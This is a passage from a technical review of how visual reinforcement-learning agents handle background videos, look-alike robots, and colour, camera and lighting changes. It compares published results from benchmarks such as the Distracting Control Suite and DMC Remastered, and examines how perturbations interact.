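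The agents trained for three million steps on ordered video but only one million on shuffled frames. Some of R2-Dreamer's drop may be due to this shorter training, although STARWM shows no such drop. DreamerV3's gains are more convincing because it made them with a third of the training.

The averages also need some care. The DreamerV3 runs used to compute the ratios scored only 555 on plain Finger Spin, compared with 886 in the original DreamerV3 paper, so every method's ratio on that task looks too high. R2-Dreamer's three runs on ordered Ball in Cup Catch ended very far apart, with a mean of 359 and a standard deviation of 405.

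### Inverse dynamics and temporal contrast

STARWM does well in both conditions on most tasks because it selects which parts of the image reach its world model. It divides the encoder's output into an 8-by-8 grid and learns four attention maps, each of which weights every cell. Cells with high weights go to the world model. The rest go to a separate stream that helps reconstruct the image but is not used when the agent practises inside the model.

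Two training signals shape the maps. The first is inverse dynamics. A small network φ receives the attended features e from two consecutive frames and has to work out which action a the agent took between them. On DM Control, its error is

‖φ(eₜ, eₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

The walker's legs help with this and the video does not, whether its frames are in order or shuffled, so the error shrinks when attention moves to the legs.

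The second signal, temporal contrast, turns the attended features into a vector u and compares vectors from different frames. Its error is

−log σ(uₜ · uₜ₊₁ / τ) − log σ(−uₜ · ũ / τ),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ is a constant, and ũ comes from a randomly chosen frame, usually in another episode. The first term is small when consecutive frames have similar vectors, and the second when unrelated frames have dissimilar ones. This favours content that stays much the same within an episode but differs between episodes. An ordered video meets both conditions.

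Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing temporal contrast and keeping inverse dynamics. Returns fell substantially with shuffled frames but stayed about the same or rose slightly with ordered video, as one would expect if the ordered video had been drawing attention away from the robot.

They argue that when the frames are shuffled, only the robot stays consistent. This is not quite true of the six main tasks, because the shuffled frames of an episode all come from one clip, so the colours of a room may still distinguish one episode from another.

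STARWM also prevents the reconstruction error from changing the attention maps. Without this barrier, the return in Walker Walk with shuffled frames fell from 873 to 181, and the maps spread almost evenly over the image. The return was 135 when the barrier was kept but both signals were removed, so that only the world model's own training shaped the maps.

Inverse dynamics is also limited because it assumes that an action has a visible effect in the next frame. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the effect by one step in a simpler environment, where actions change a geometric shape, the share of attention on the shape dropped from 85% to 44%. It recovered to 82% when they trained φ on the pair of frames in which the effect appeared.

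### Why ordered video hides the target in Reacher

The target in Reacher is a disc that stays in one place throughout the episode. Training on inverse dynamics leads the model to represent the arm, because the actions move it, but doesn't encourage it to represent the disc. Whether the world model represents the disc therefore depends on temporal contrast.

With shuffled frames, the disc suits this signal well because it is in the same place in consecutive frames and usually in a different place in other episodes. The background does not suit it, since Zhang and colleagues drew a new clip and a new frame at every step for this task. STARWM reached a return of 690.

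With ordered video, the background, like the disc, stays similar from frame to frame and differs between episodes, but it covers far more of the image. The contrast signal can therefore be satisfied using the background instead of the disc, and the return was only 391. When the researchers also trained the attention maps to predict reward, the return rose to 789. Reward in Reacher depends on where the arm is relative to the disc, so predicting it well requires information about both.

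The gap between 690 and 391 is only about twice its standard error, with three runs in each condition. The ordered runs were three times as long, so shorter training doesn't explain the gap. A more direct test supports the explanation. In the environment with geometric shapes, the researchers added an object that kept its colour and position for the whole episode and did not respond to actions. They trained a small network to read the object's position from the world model's state. The network recovered about 80% of the variance in position with shuffled backgrounds, compared with at most 13% with ordered video.

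Some agents do well in Reacher with ordered video. DreamerV3 scored 881 and R2-Dreamer 947, both above STARWM-R, but with shuffled frames their scores fell to 450 and 66. Ordered video interferes with one particular training signal, which STARWM without reward guidance depends on to find the target.

Ball in Cup Catch is difficult for a related reason. The ball moves only as an indirect result of the cup's motion, so inverse dynamics captures little information about it. The ball's position also varies within an episode, so temporal contrast does not favour it under either background. STARWM scored around 100 in both conditions. Reward guidance raised this to about 300, still far below the 965 that DreamerV3 reached on the plain task.

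Zhang and colleagues conclude that observation alone cannot show whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task. Designers who choose how much weight to give temporal contrast are in effect guessing whether it does, and reward provides the information they lack.

### A second robot in the background

The backgrounds described so far look quite unlike the robot, so an encoder could in principle ignore them by learning the robot's shape and colours. In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022) prevented this in one background video in three by showing a recording of the same robot, or a similar one, moving behind the robot that the agent controlled. They wanted to imitate scenes such as traffic, where other cars resemble the agent's own.

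The InfoPower agent does not reconstruct its observations. It prioritises information related to its actions, partly through inverse dynamics, as STARWM does. On Walker Stand with the mixed backgrounds, it scored 624 after a million steps, compared with 485 for a contrastive version of Dreamer, 221 for the bisimulation agent and 157 for Dreamer itself. Since two thirds of these videos had no second robot, the scores do not show how much the look-alike robots hurt performance.

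Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran a test in which the background always contained a shifted copy of the robot. The table compares returns in that test after a million steps with returns on greyscale driving-video backgrounds after 800,000 steps. TIA, one of the agents compared, learns one world model for the task and another for the distractors.

| Agent | Walker Walk, driving videos | Walker Walk, second walker | Cheetah Run, driving videos | Cheetah Run, second cheetah |
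|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoPower | 972 | 278 | 572 | 207 |
| TIA | 948 | 152 | 579 | 115 |
| Bisimulation agent | 630 | 104 | 277 | 78 |
| Contrastive Dreamer | Not reported | 164 | Not reported | 110 |

All three agents with scores in both settings did far worse with the second robot, despite the longer training. InfoPower remained the best of the four, but its return in Walker Walk was less than a third of what it earned with driving videos. The driving-video scores for TIA and the bisimulation agent come from the papers that introduced those agents, so small differences between those columns mean little.

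Agents can't filter out a look-alike by appearance, because it has the same shape, colour and texture as the controlled robot. Predictability doesn't help much either, since the recorded robot moves under the same physics. The reliable difference is that only the controlled robot responds to the agent's actions, and detecting this takes at least two frames and knowledge of the action. In Walker and Cheetah, agents might also use position, because the camera keeps the controlled robot near the middle of the image, but the low scores suggest that these agents did not make good use of it.

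In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in four tasks. They call look-alikes homogeneous distractors and ordinary videos heterogeneous ones. In their "agent shifted" setting, the second robot replays movements recorded while TIA was training on the same task, and the background contains no natural video.

Dreamer, which does not filter out distractors, did better in this setting than every method except Wang and colleagues' own. They suggest that this is because Dreamer keeps all the information about the real robot, even though it also keeps the copy. A filter can lose that information by keeping the wrong robot. TIA is especially prone to this mistake because it relies on distractors taking up most of the image, and a second robot takes up little of it.

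Their method, AD3, treats the distractor as if it had actions. From two consecutive frames and the agent's action, it infers a short code for the changes that the action does not explain. One world model uses the agent's actions and another uses the inferred codes, and the agent learns its policy only in the first model. With the second robot present, AD3 reached returns of 435 in Walker Run and 99 in Hopper Hop, compared with 63 and 0 for the bisimulation agent. When Wang and colleagues inferred the codes without the agent's action, AD3's returns fell to 240 and 59.

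Another experiment, on Cheetah Run and Walker Run, varied the action input to the distractor's world model. With the second robot's true recorded actions, the two models separated the robots almost perfectly, and they did about as well with the inferred codes. With no actions, the task model kept both robots. With the agent's own actions, the models swapped roles, and the task model reconstructed the second robot.

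## Changes of colour, texture, light and camera, alone and combined

A video background leaves the robot's appearance unchanged from training. Other perturbations recolour the robot and the floor, move the lights or shift the camera. Most of the evidence on these perturbations comes from three benchmarks from 2020 and 2021 and from agents of the same years, mainly soft actor-critic and QT-Opt with and without random crop. Agents have since improved, so the scores below are a better guide to which changes reduce performance most than to how well current agents perform.

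### The colour and camera rules of the Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues set the strength of each perturbation with a difficulty scale β from 0 to 1. For colours, β is the most that any channel (red, green or blue) may differ from its original value x, as a share of the channel's range. At the start of each episode, the suite picks a new value for each channel uniformly at random between x − β and x + β. In the static version, the object keeps this colour for the whole episode. In the dynamic version, the suite adds a small random amount at each step, typically about 0.03β, and clips the result to stay within β of x.

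At β = 0.2, a colour channel can move by up to 51 levels out of 255, and a typical step is about 1.5 levels, or 0.03β. Because random steps partly cancel, n steps move the colour only about √n times as far as one step. Drifting by the full β would take about (1 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,100 steps, more than an episode contains. The agent sees three frames at a time, over which the colour barely changes. This may be why agents trained on plain images did about equally well with drifting and fixed colours.

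For the camera, the suite randomises four numbers: two angles that place the camera on a dome around the robot, its distance from the robot, and its roll, which tilts the picture sideways. The limits are

largest angle = πβ / 2,

distance = between (1 − 0.5β) and (1 + 1.5β) times the original.

At β = 0.2, the largest angle is π × 0.2 / 2 ≈ 0.314 radians, or 18 degrees in each direction, and the distance ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. Apparent size is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the robot appears at 77% to 111% of its usual size. At β = 1, the angles reach 90 degrees, and the distance ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 times the original.

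In Walker and Cheetah, where the camera normally follows the robot, the suite keeps the camera aimed at the robot's current position. In tasks with a fixed camera, such as Cartpole, the suite aims the camera at the robot's starting position, so the cart may leave a close-up view if it slides far enough.

In the dynamic setting, the camera's velocity changes at random. Its top rolling speed is πβ / 50 per step, so at that speed it goes from level to its largest tilt in 25 steps, whatever the value of β. Colours drift much more slowly. Each needs more than a thousand steps to cover its range, so the palette stays almost constant even in the dynamic setting.

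After clean training, the best agents lost half their score at a colour difficulty of about 0.6 and a camera difficulty of about 0.2, compared with less than 0.1 for video backgrounds. At a colour difficulty of 0.6, a channel that starts in the middle of its range can take any value, so these agents still earned half their usual score with objects of almost any colour. The 18-degree tilt possible at a camera difficulty of 0.2 may look milder to a person, but random crop does not prepare an agent for it, because cropping shifts every pixel by the same amount in the same direction. The tilt moves a point 40 pixels from the centre of the picture by about 2 × 40 × sin 9° ≈ 12.5 pixels, upwards on one side and downwards on the other.

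Large camera changes have remained difficult. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained nine agents on plain images and tested them with camera rotations of up to 27 degrees (β = 0.3) and 72 degrees (β = 0.8). The performance of all nine dropped sharply, and in Cartpole Swingup the robot sometimes left the view. As printed, the paper's distance formula puts the camera at 0.15 to 0.75 times its original distance when β is 0.3. Stone and colleagues' rule gives 0.85 to 1.45, so the same β may not be equally difficult under both rules.

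### New colours for the whole scene

The colour settings of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark randomise the colours of the background, floor and robot all at once, with stronger changes in color_hard than in color_easy. Hansen and Wang trained the same four methods as in their video tests, using only plain images, and published these first scores. Each cell gives the mean return over five runs on color_easy, then on color_hard.

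| Task | CURL | RAD | PAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 645 / 445 | 636 / 400 | 687 / 468 | 811 / 692 |
| Walker Stand | 866 / 662 | 807 / 644 | 894 / 797 | 960 / 893 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 668 / 454 | 763 / 590 | 812 / 630 | 859 / 805 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 565 / 231 | 727 / 541 | 775 / 563 | 969 / 949 |
| Finger Spin | 781 / 691 | 789 / 667 | 870 / 803 | 855 / 793 |
| Mean of the five | 705 / 497 | 744 / 568 | 808 / 652 | 891 / 826 |

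Every method scored lower on color_hard than on color_easy in every task. SODA kept 93% of its mean score, and CURL kept 70%. Recolouring still lowered scores far less than the harder video setting did. RAD, which is soft actor-critic with random crop, scored 400 in Walker Walk on color_hard and 56 on video_hard.

On average, color_hard was about as difficult as video_easy. Over the five tasks, RAD averaged 568 with new colours and 521 with videos in the sky, and PAD averaged 652 and 660. The gap varied widely between tasks. RAD did much worse with new colours than with videos in Walker Walk (400 against 606) and much better in Cartpole Swingup (590 against 373). The Walker Walk result fits the fact that color_hard repaints the robot and its floor, while video_easy leaves both as they were in training.

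The kind of image alteration used in training also mattered. Besides random overlay, Hansen and Wang tried random convolution, which filters the image with random weights, changing colours and fine texture but mostly preserving outlines. SODA with random convolution handled new colours well but did worse on videos. On video_easy it scored 363 in Finger Spin and 635 in Walker Walk, while SODA with overlays scored 695 and 768. Overlays prepared the agent for both tests, even though they don't resemble a recoloured scene. Hansen and Wang conjecture that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation.

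Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 with a very different agent, which plans inside a learned world model. When they replaced overlays with random convolution, the agent remained competitive on colour changes, but its performance dropped sharply on video backgrounds. An agent can apparently learn to ignore colour without learning to ignore unfamiliar shapes.

### DMC Remastered, one factor at a time

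In DMC Remastered, a number called the visual seed determines a scene's whole appearance. The floor has one of more than 300 textures, including rock, grass, sand, ice and concrete, and the background is one of more than 100 landscape photographs. The robot's body can be any colour. The camera and lights vary within small ranges, which Grigsby and Qi chose for each type of robot after generating many images and checking that everything important stayed in view. A separate seed sets the robot's starting pose.

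Users can also switch on one factor at a time to see which ones lower performance. Grigsby and Qi trained agents on plain images and tested them on 100 visual seeds with three starting poses each. The table gives mean returns over five runs. Yarats and colleagues introduced the autoencoder agent. The last two agents combine cropping with a stronger alteration. Colour jitter shuffles the colour palette, and network randomization applies layers with random weights, much like random convolution.

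| Task and agent | Plain | Light | Camera | Body colour | Floor | Background | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball in Cup Catch** | | | | | | | |
| Autoencoder | 647 | 611 | 490 | 335 | 105 | 108 | 99 |
| CURL | 823 | 707 | 767 | 342 | 169 | 107 | 109 |
| Crop only | 935 | 919 | 873 | 261 | 147 | 119 | 103 |
| Crop and colour jitter | 956 | 955 | 890 | 928 | 949 | 509 | 322 |
| Crop and network randomization | 949 | 948 | 865 | 938 | 933 | 582 | 411 |
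| **Walker Walk** | | | | | | | |
| Autoencoder | 644 | 538 | 146 | 317 | 32 | 54 | 25 |
| CURL | 623 | 473 | 533 | 232 | 26 | 46 | 25 |
| Crop only | 919 | 830 | 518 | 551 | 31 | 106 | 28 |
| Crop and colour jitter | 925 | 905 | 460 | 853 | 535 | 240 | 72 |

Changing the light did little harm to the crop-only agent, which lost 2% of its return in Ball in Cup Catch and 10% in Walker Walk. A new floor texture reduced its return in the same two tasks by 84% and 97%, and a new background by 87% and 88%. The floor plays no part in Ball in Cup Catch, so the unfamiliar texture itself must have caused the failure there, not a lack of information about the ground.

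With a new floor in that task, the crop-only agent scored 147 and the colour-jitter agent 949, almost its full training return. Changing the colour of the cup and ball also barely affected the colour-jitter agent. Colour jitter helped less with landscape backgrounds, where the agent still lost almost half its return. One possible reason is that an agent trained to ignore colour must still handle edges. It has already seen them on the plain suite's checkerboard floor, but a landscape photograph adds them where the training images had almost none. Network randomization also made the encoder's output vary less between floor textures when this was measured directly.

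Grigsby and Qi write that all methods adapt well to changes of light, but their results for Cheetah Run are an exception. The crop-only agent's score fell from 713 to 322, a loss of 55%, and colour jitter only reduced the loss to 39%. The finding also depends on which properties of light a benchmark changes. DMC Remastered varies the position of the lights and properties such as how diffuse they are. Park and colleagues also changed the colour of the light, which tints everything it reaches. Under the hard version of that change, the normalised score of TD-MPC2, a recent world-model agent, fell to about 0.32, the same as with a hard change of background colour.

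Grigsby and Qi suggest that random crop prepares an agent for small camera movements, since both shift the image. Across their tasks, agents trained with larger shifts did keep a larger share of their return under camera changes. The autoencoder agent trained without cropping, the crop-only agent shifted images by up to 4 pixels, and CURL crops from a larger picture, which allows shifts of about 8 pixels either way.

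| Task | Autoencoder, no crop | Crop only, 4 pixels | CURL, about 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Cartpole Balance | 40% | 89% | 94% |
| Walker Walk | 23% | 56% | 86% |
| Finger Spin | 12% | 48% | 71% |
| Cheetah Run | 9% | 36% | 78% |

This evidence is only suggestive, because the three agents also differ in how they train their encoders, and CURL started from lower returns than the crop-only agent in every task here. In Walker Walk, CURL and the crop-only agent ended at almost the same return, 533 and 518. Training one algorithm with several crop widths and then moving the camera would settle the question.

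When all the factors changed together, the generalization errors of the autoencoder agent, CURL and the crop-only agent across six tasks ranged from 74% in Cartpole Balance to 100% in Finger Spin. In Finger Spin, the autoencoder agent's score fell from 622 to 0.1. Colour jitter reduced the error to 66% in Ball in Cup Catch, but the error was still 92% in Walker Walk.

When Grigsby and Qi trained agents from scratch in three redesigned versions of Walker Walk, CURL and the autoencoder agent did well in all three. The crop-only agent collapsed early in one of them. The researchers did not establish why, although they saw a similar effect with another group's code. On more than 60 versions of Ball in Cup Catch, they found the new scenes only slightly harder to learn than the plain one. Most of the drop in performance at test time must therefore come from the agents' unfamiliarity with the new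 scenes.

### The combined benchmark

The Distracting Control Suite's main benchmark applies camera, colour and background changes together. Unlike in the threshold tests above, the agents train with the distractors from the start. Stone and colleagues define two difficulties:

- The easy setting has β = 0.1 for camera and colours, and four background videos. Angles reach 9 degrees, and colours move by up to a tenth of their range.
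- The medium setting has β = 0.2 for camera and colours, and eight background videos.

They also trained blind agents. These use the same parameters as the medium setting, but the camera faces backwards, so the image shows nothing relevant to the task. Their scores estimate how much reward an agent can get without seeing the robot.

The table gives mean returns over the six tasks after 500,000 simulator steps.

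| Agent | Plain | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no crop | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| Soft actor-critic, one crop | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| Soft actor-critic, two crops | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt, no crop | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt, one crop | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt, two crops | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

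The agents with cropping scored 801 to 836 on the plain tasks, but only 166 to 343 in the easy setting and 89 to 170 in the medium one. With dynamic distractors at medium difficulty, they barely beat the blind agents. All six methods scored between 86 and 103, and random crop, which had tripled soft actor-critic's score on the plain tasks, added only 3 points. Scores this close to blind can't be used to separate good methods from bad ones, so the easy setting was more informative in 2021.

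The averages again cover very different tasks. In the easy setting, QT-Opt with one crop scored higher with static distractors than with dynamic ones in Finger Spin (711 against 393), but lower in Reacher Easy (181 against 428). Walker Walk and Cheetah Run generally had the lowest scores. In Walker Walk at medium difficulty, cropping seems to have hurt QT-Opt, which scored about 64 with one crop and about 112 without, for both static and dynamic distractors. On the plain version of the task, one crop raised its score from 264 to 648.

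The ranking of the methods also changed. On the plain DM Control tasks, soft actor-critic and QT-Opt with one crop scored about the same, at 836 (standard error 29) and 820 (standard error 3). In the static easy setting, QT-Opt led by 317 to 182, a gap of more than five standard errors. With dynamic distractors, it led by 343 to 270, only about twice the standard error. Scores on the plain tasks gave no reason to prefer QT-Opt, although it did better in these two settings.

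Stone and colleagues do not explain why QT-Opt did better. Its advantage appeared when agents trained with distractors present. After training without distractors, the agents based on soft actor-critic coped better with new colours. QT-Opt's advantage may therefore reflect how well each algorithm learns from images with distractors more than how well it tolerates unfamiliar images.

### Testing for interaction

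To find out whether the distractors make each other worse, Stone and colleagues also trained agents with each distractor alone, at the strengths used in the combined benchmark. They divided each score by the same method's score on the plain tasks and multiplied the three shares together. For QT-Opt with one crop and easy dynamic distractors, camera changes left 0.80 of the plain score, colours 0.97 and backgrounds 0.87. The expected share is

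0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68.

The agent that trained with all three kept only 0.42 of its return. It earned 343, while multiplying the fractions for the separate changes would predict about 554. The table gives the same comparison for both algorithms with one crop.

| Setting | Algorithm | Camera | Colour | Background | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | Soft actor-critic | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
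| Easy, static | QT-Opt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | Soft actor-critic | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Easy, dynamic | QT-Opt | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | Soft actor-critic | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Medium, static | QT-Opt | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | Soft actor-critic | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
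| Medium, dynamic | QT-Opt | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Stone and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, including those for agents with two crops, and the observed share was below the product in all of them. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, such as the one between 0.24 and 0.22 in the first row, which is within the standard error of about 0.03. The gaps were largest for dynamic distractors at medium difficulty, where the observed share was less than half the product.

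The product is the right prediction only if each distractor removes a fixed fraction of the return left by the others. If the losses add up instead, the worked example's losses of 0.20, 0.03 and 0.13 leave 0.64, which is also above the observed 0.42. But in five of the table's eight rows, adding the losses predicts less return than the agents kept. For QT-Opt with static distractors at medium difficulty, it predicts 0.03, and the agent kept 0.20. Whether distractors seem to make each other worse therefore depends partly on whether the prediction multiplies or adds their effects.

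Multiplication also assumes that returns can fall to zero. In Grigsby and Qi's results for Walker Walk, the crop-only agent's five single-factor shares multiply to about 0.0012, which predicts a return of 1.1. The agent earned 28, because even a walker that falls over collects some reward. This minimum reward pushes observed scores above the product, so it cannot have produced the shortfall that Stone and colleagues found and, if anything, made it look smaller.

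Averaging over tasks is a bigger problem. Suppose camera changes reduce the return to zero in one task and new backgrounds reduce it to zero in another. Averaged over the two tasks, each change alone leaves a share of 0.5, so multiplication predicts 0.25 for both together. The true share is 0, even though neither change makes the other's effect worse. Stone and colleagues multiply shares averaged over six tasks, and these tasks differ in their sensitivity to each change.

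Each row compares separately trained agents: one trained on plain images, one for each distractor and one for all three together. An agent that rarely finds reward has little to learn from, so a moderate increase in visual difficulty could prevent it from learning the task at all within 500,000 steps. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect slower learning. One could separate this from the distractors' effect on a trained agent by taking an agent trained with all three and removing them one at a time during testing.

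DMC Remastered avoids this complication because it tests the same trained agent on each factor alone and then on all of them together. The same multiplication gives mixed results for Grigsby and Qi's returns. The colour-jitter agent did worse than predicted in Ball in Cup Catch, where it kept 34% of its return against a predicted 48%, and in Finger Spin, where it kept 10% against 16%. It did better than predicted in Walker Walk, where it kept 8% against 7%, and in Cheetah Run, where it kept 7% against 3%. An agent can do better than the product when two changes do the same damage, since a second unfamiliar texture matters little once the first has ruined the encoder's output.

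Distractors can also interact in the scene itself. Grigsby and Qi note that moving Reacher's overhead camera brings some of the background into view. A new body colour can make a robot blend into a background video that its old colour would have stood out against. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), which still uses the suite's three distractors, notes that background or camera motion can overlap with the robot's movement and obscure its state. Such interactions would be strongest when everything moves, which fits the larger gaps with dynamic distractors.

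### Later tests on robot arms

Later research on robot arms has studied the question, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. The policies learn from demonstrations and each trial either succeeds or fails, so the numbers cannot be applied to DM Control, but the statistical problem is the same.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested one policy with pairs of perturbations, including changes of camera, light and sensor noise, over 2,000 trials each. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of the four. The paper's measure of interaction is a covariance, which simplifies to

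(s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / S².

This gap is negative exactly when s₁₁/s₀₀ is smaller than Stone and colleagues' product, (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀). The gaps were consistently negative, which the paper attributes to perturbations interacting inside the policy's learned representation.

When the success rate under combined perturbations is lower than the product of the separate success rates, the gap does not prove that the perturbations interact, as Sawada and Kasahara (2026) show in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. They tested six perturbations separately and then all together, using the same starting positions and perturbation values. In their invented example, there are six starting positions, and three of the perturbations each cause one failure, always from a different position. The product of the success rates is (5/6)³ ≈ 0.58, but the agent succeeds under every separate perturbation from only three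 positions, or 0.50. If it succeeds from only two positions when all six perturbations are applied together, the success rate is 0.33. The drop from 0.58 to 0.50 arises because the failures fall on different positions, and only the drop from 0.50 to 0.33 comes from combining the perturbations.

In the actual tests of combined perturbations, the policies failed from some starting positions where they had succeeded under each perturbation alone, and succeeded from others where they had failed under at least one. These two effects could cancel out. In one case, the difference between them was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the outcome changed for 29.0% of the starting positions. Total success rates can therefore match a prediction even when the perturbations interact considerably.

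Some combinations are so damaging that it hardly matters how the expected success rate is calculated from the single perturbations. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), Cosmos Policy succeeded in 82% to 99% of trials under each of four perturbations, but in only about 12% under three combinations of two or three of them. Multiplying all four rates, which assumes independent failures, still gives 69%. The paper's main measure compares success under a combination with success under its most harmful single perturbation. According to the paper, a lower score under the combination does not by itself establish an interaction, because independent failures also accumulate.

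Stone and colleagues' published averages cannot be used to separate effects the way Sawada and Kasahara do. For that, researchers would have to test one trained agent from the same starting pose, applying the same colours, camera path and video clip first separately and then together. DMC Remastered has separate seeds for appearance and starting pose and a switch for each factor, so it already has most of what this test would need on DM Control.

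## Training on plain images or with distractors present

A researcher can show an agent a video background only after training or from the first training episode onward. The two protocols test different abilities, even when they use the same images.

### What each protocol tests

An agent trained on plain images has had no reason to learn to ignore the distractors it meets in the test, so its score depends on how its encoder happens to respond to unfamiliar pixels. An agent trained with distractors has to find the robot and the reward amid clutter, but it has hundreds of episodes to learn that the clutter is irrelevant. If the test uses the same few videos as training, the agent can do well by memorising how the robot looks in front of each one. Testing on videos held back from training shows whether it has learned to ignore backgrounds more generally.

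| Training images | Test images | What a high score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | With distractors | Tolerating variation that never appeared in training |
| With distractors | With the same distractors | Learning the task through clutter, possibly by memorising the clutter |
| With distractors | With new distractors of the same kind | Learning the task and a way of filtering that works on new clutter |

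An algorithm can fail when it is trained on plain images and tested with videos, yet learn well when the same videos are present during training. Even Stone and colleagues' best agents trained on plain images lost half their return when the video was barely visible. But QT-Opt with random crop, trained with four moving clips at full strength, reached 87% of the return it got with plain images. Failure after training on plain images may therefore only reflect the lack of videos in training, and it does not show that the algorithm is unable to learn to filter them out.

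Training with a distractor present can also reduce return more than encountering it only at test time. Soft actor-critic with random crop reached 64% of its return on plain images when it was trained with fixed colour changes of strength 0.2. By comparison, the best agents trained on plain images lost half their return only at strength 0.6. Slower learning may explain part of the loss, because the agent had to learn the task and adapt to the colour changes within the same 500,000 steps.

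An agent can score well on familiar backgrounds without ignoring them. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* compares its method, VIBES, with DreamerV3 on a simulated robot arm in front of 88 real indoor scenes, using the same scenes for training and testing. On a cube-lifting task, DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference within the variation between runs. For each camera image they examined, the researchers then found the five images from other episodes that each model represented most similarly. For DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance.

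DreamerV3 evidently still tracked the room, yet scored high. The comparison is not quite even, because DreamerV3 also had about twice as many interactions with the simulator. Testing both agents in rooms neither had seen would have been stricter.

Training with distractors need not lower the final return if the agent can tell which parts of the image matter. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) modified DreamerV3 to reconstruct only the task-relevant parts of the image. The simulator supplied masks marking these parts during training, while the agent's input remained the full cluttered image. With these masks, agents trained with distractors could match agents trained without any. Kim and colleagues also replaced the simulator's masks with those of a segmentation model adapted to the task with one, five or ten labelled examples, and this version often did as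 well. The cluttered images therefore contained enough information for control, but agents trained without masks had lacked a good signal for finding it.

### Increasing the number of training videos

Stone and colleagues studied memorisation by varying the number of background clips, up to the full 60. They trained each agent with the videos at full strength, then tested it on its training clips and on the 30 held-out ones.

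As the number of training clips grew, scores on those clips fell. Scores on the unseen clips rose at first and then levelled off.

One would expect both trends if agents partly memorise their backgrounds. An agent trained with four clips sees each one in about 125 episodes, but an agent trained with 60 sees each one in only about eight. As the number of clips grows, the agent benefits less from memorising them and more from learning features that work across many backgrounds, which also help on new clips.

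The levelling-off is harder to interpret. The agents may have learned all that this kind of algorithm can learn from more clips, or they may have needed more training, since every agent trained for the same number of steps regardless of how many clips it saw. Longer training with all 60 clips would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Training scores also do not fall for every algorithm at every step. When the number of moving clips rose from four to eight, QT-Opt slipped slightly, but soft actor-critic with two crops improved from 63% of its plain return to 76%. Stone and colleagues write in their summary that generalization to new backgrounds does not improve with additional scenes. This is true only after an initial rise, which their detailed account mentions.

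Compared with training on plain images, training with distractors present helped most with video backgrounds, somewhat with camera changes, and hardly at all with colour changes. Weak colour changes left little room for improvement. Soft actor-critic with two crops scored as high with colour changes of strength 0.1 as on the plain tasks.

Part of the benefit of training with background distractors may come from agents getting used to the suite's transparent floors, since agents trained on plain images had seen only opaque ones. Training agents with a transparent floor and a plain sky, then testing them with video backgrounds, would show how much of the benefit comes from the floor.

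### One grey video or a new colour video each episode

Many papers describe their distractors simply as natural videos from Kinetics but use them in very different ways. In *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023), Becker, Mossburger and colleagues compared six earlier papers and found two protocols.

Four of the papers introduced the bisimulation agent, TIA, Denoised MDP and RePo, a world model that discards whatever it cannot predict. Their released code converts the footage to greyscale and picks one video when the environment starts. It keeps that video across episodes, so the agent trains with a single background video. The other two papers, which introduced the world models TPC and DreamerPro, use colour footage and choose a random stretch of a random video for every episode. They also train on the Kinetics training set and test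 on the validation set, so the test videos are new to the agent.

Li independently notes that the bisimulation work used grey videos. Becker and colleagues mention held-out test videos only for the colour protocol.

A single fixed video is at the easy end of the scale tested by Stone and colleagues, where an agent gets the most practice with each background. A world model that has to represent everything in the image can learn one grey video, but it has much more to learn when each episode shows a different video in colour.

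Becker and colleagues used the harder protocol for their own tests, on seven DM Control tasks with five runs each. They trained every agent for a million steps on images of 64 by 64 pixels and combined the results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. TIA, Denoised MDP and the bisimulation agent did not exceed a return of 200. With grey driving videos, TIA had reached 948 on a single task, Walker Walk. RePo did better than these three agents and performed about as well as DreamerPro.

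According to the researchers, TIA and Denoised MDP could not learn a useful representation or policy with varied colour footage because both still have to model the irrelevant part of the image, and their world models could not fit the data well enough. Contrastive methods, which learn to match related observations and tell them apart from others, do not need to model the background in such detail.

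This account is plausible, but the harder protocol changes the colour, the number of videos and the choice of test videos together, so the results do not show which matters most. The researchers also kept each method's original settings, which for some methods came from the easier protocol. Retuning them might recover part of the lost performance.

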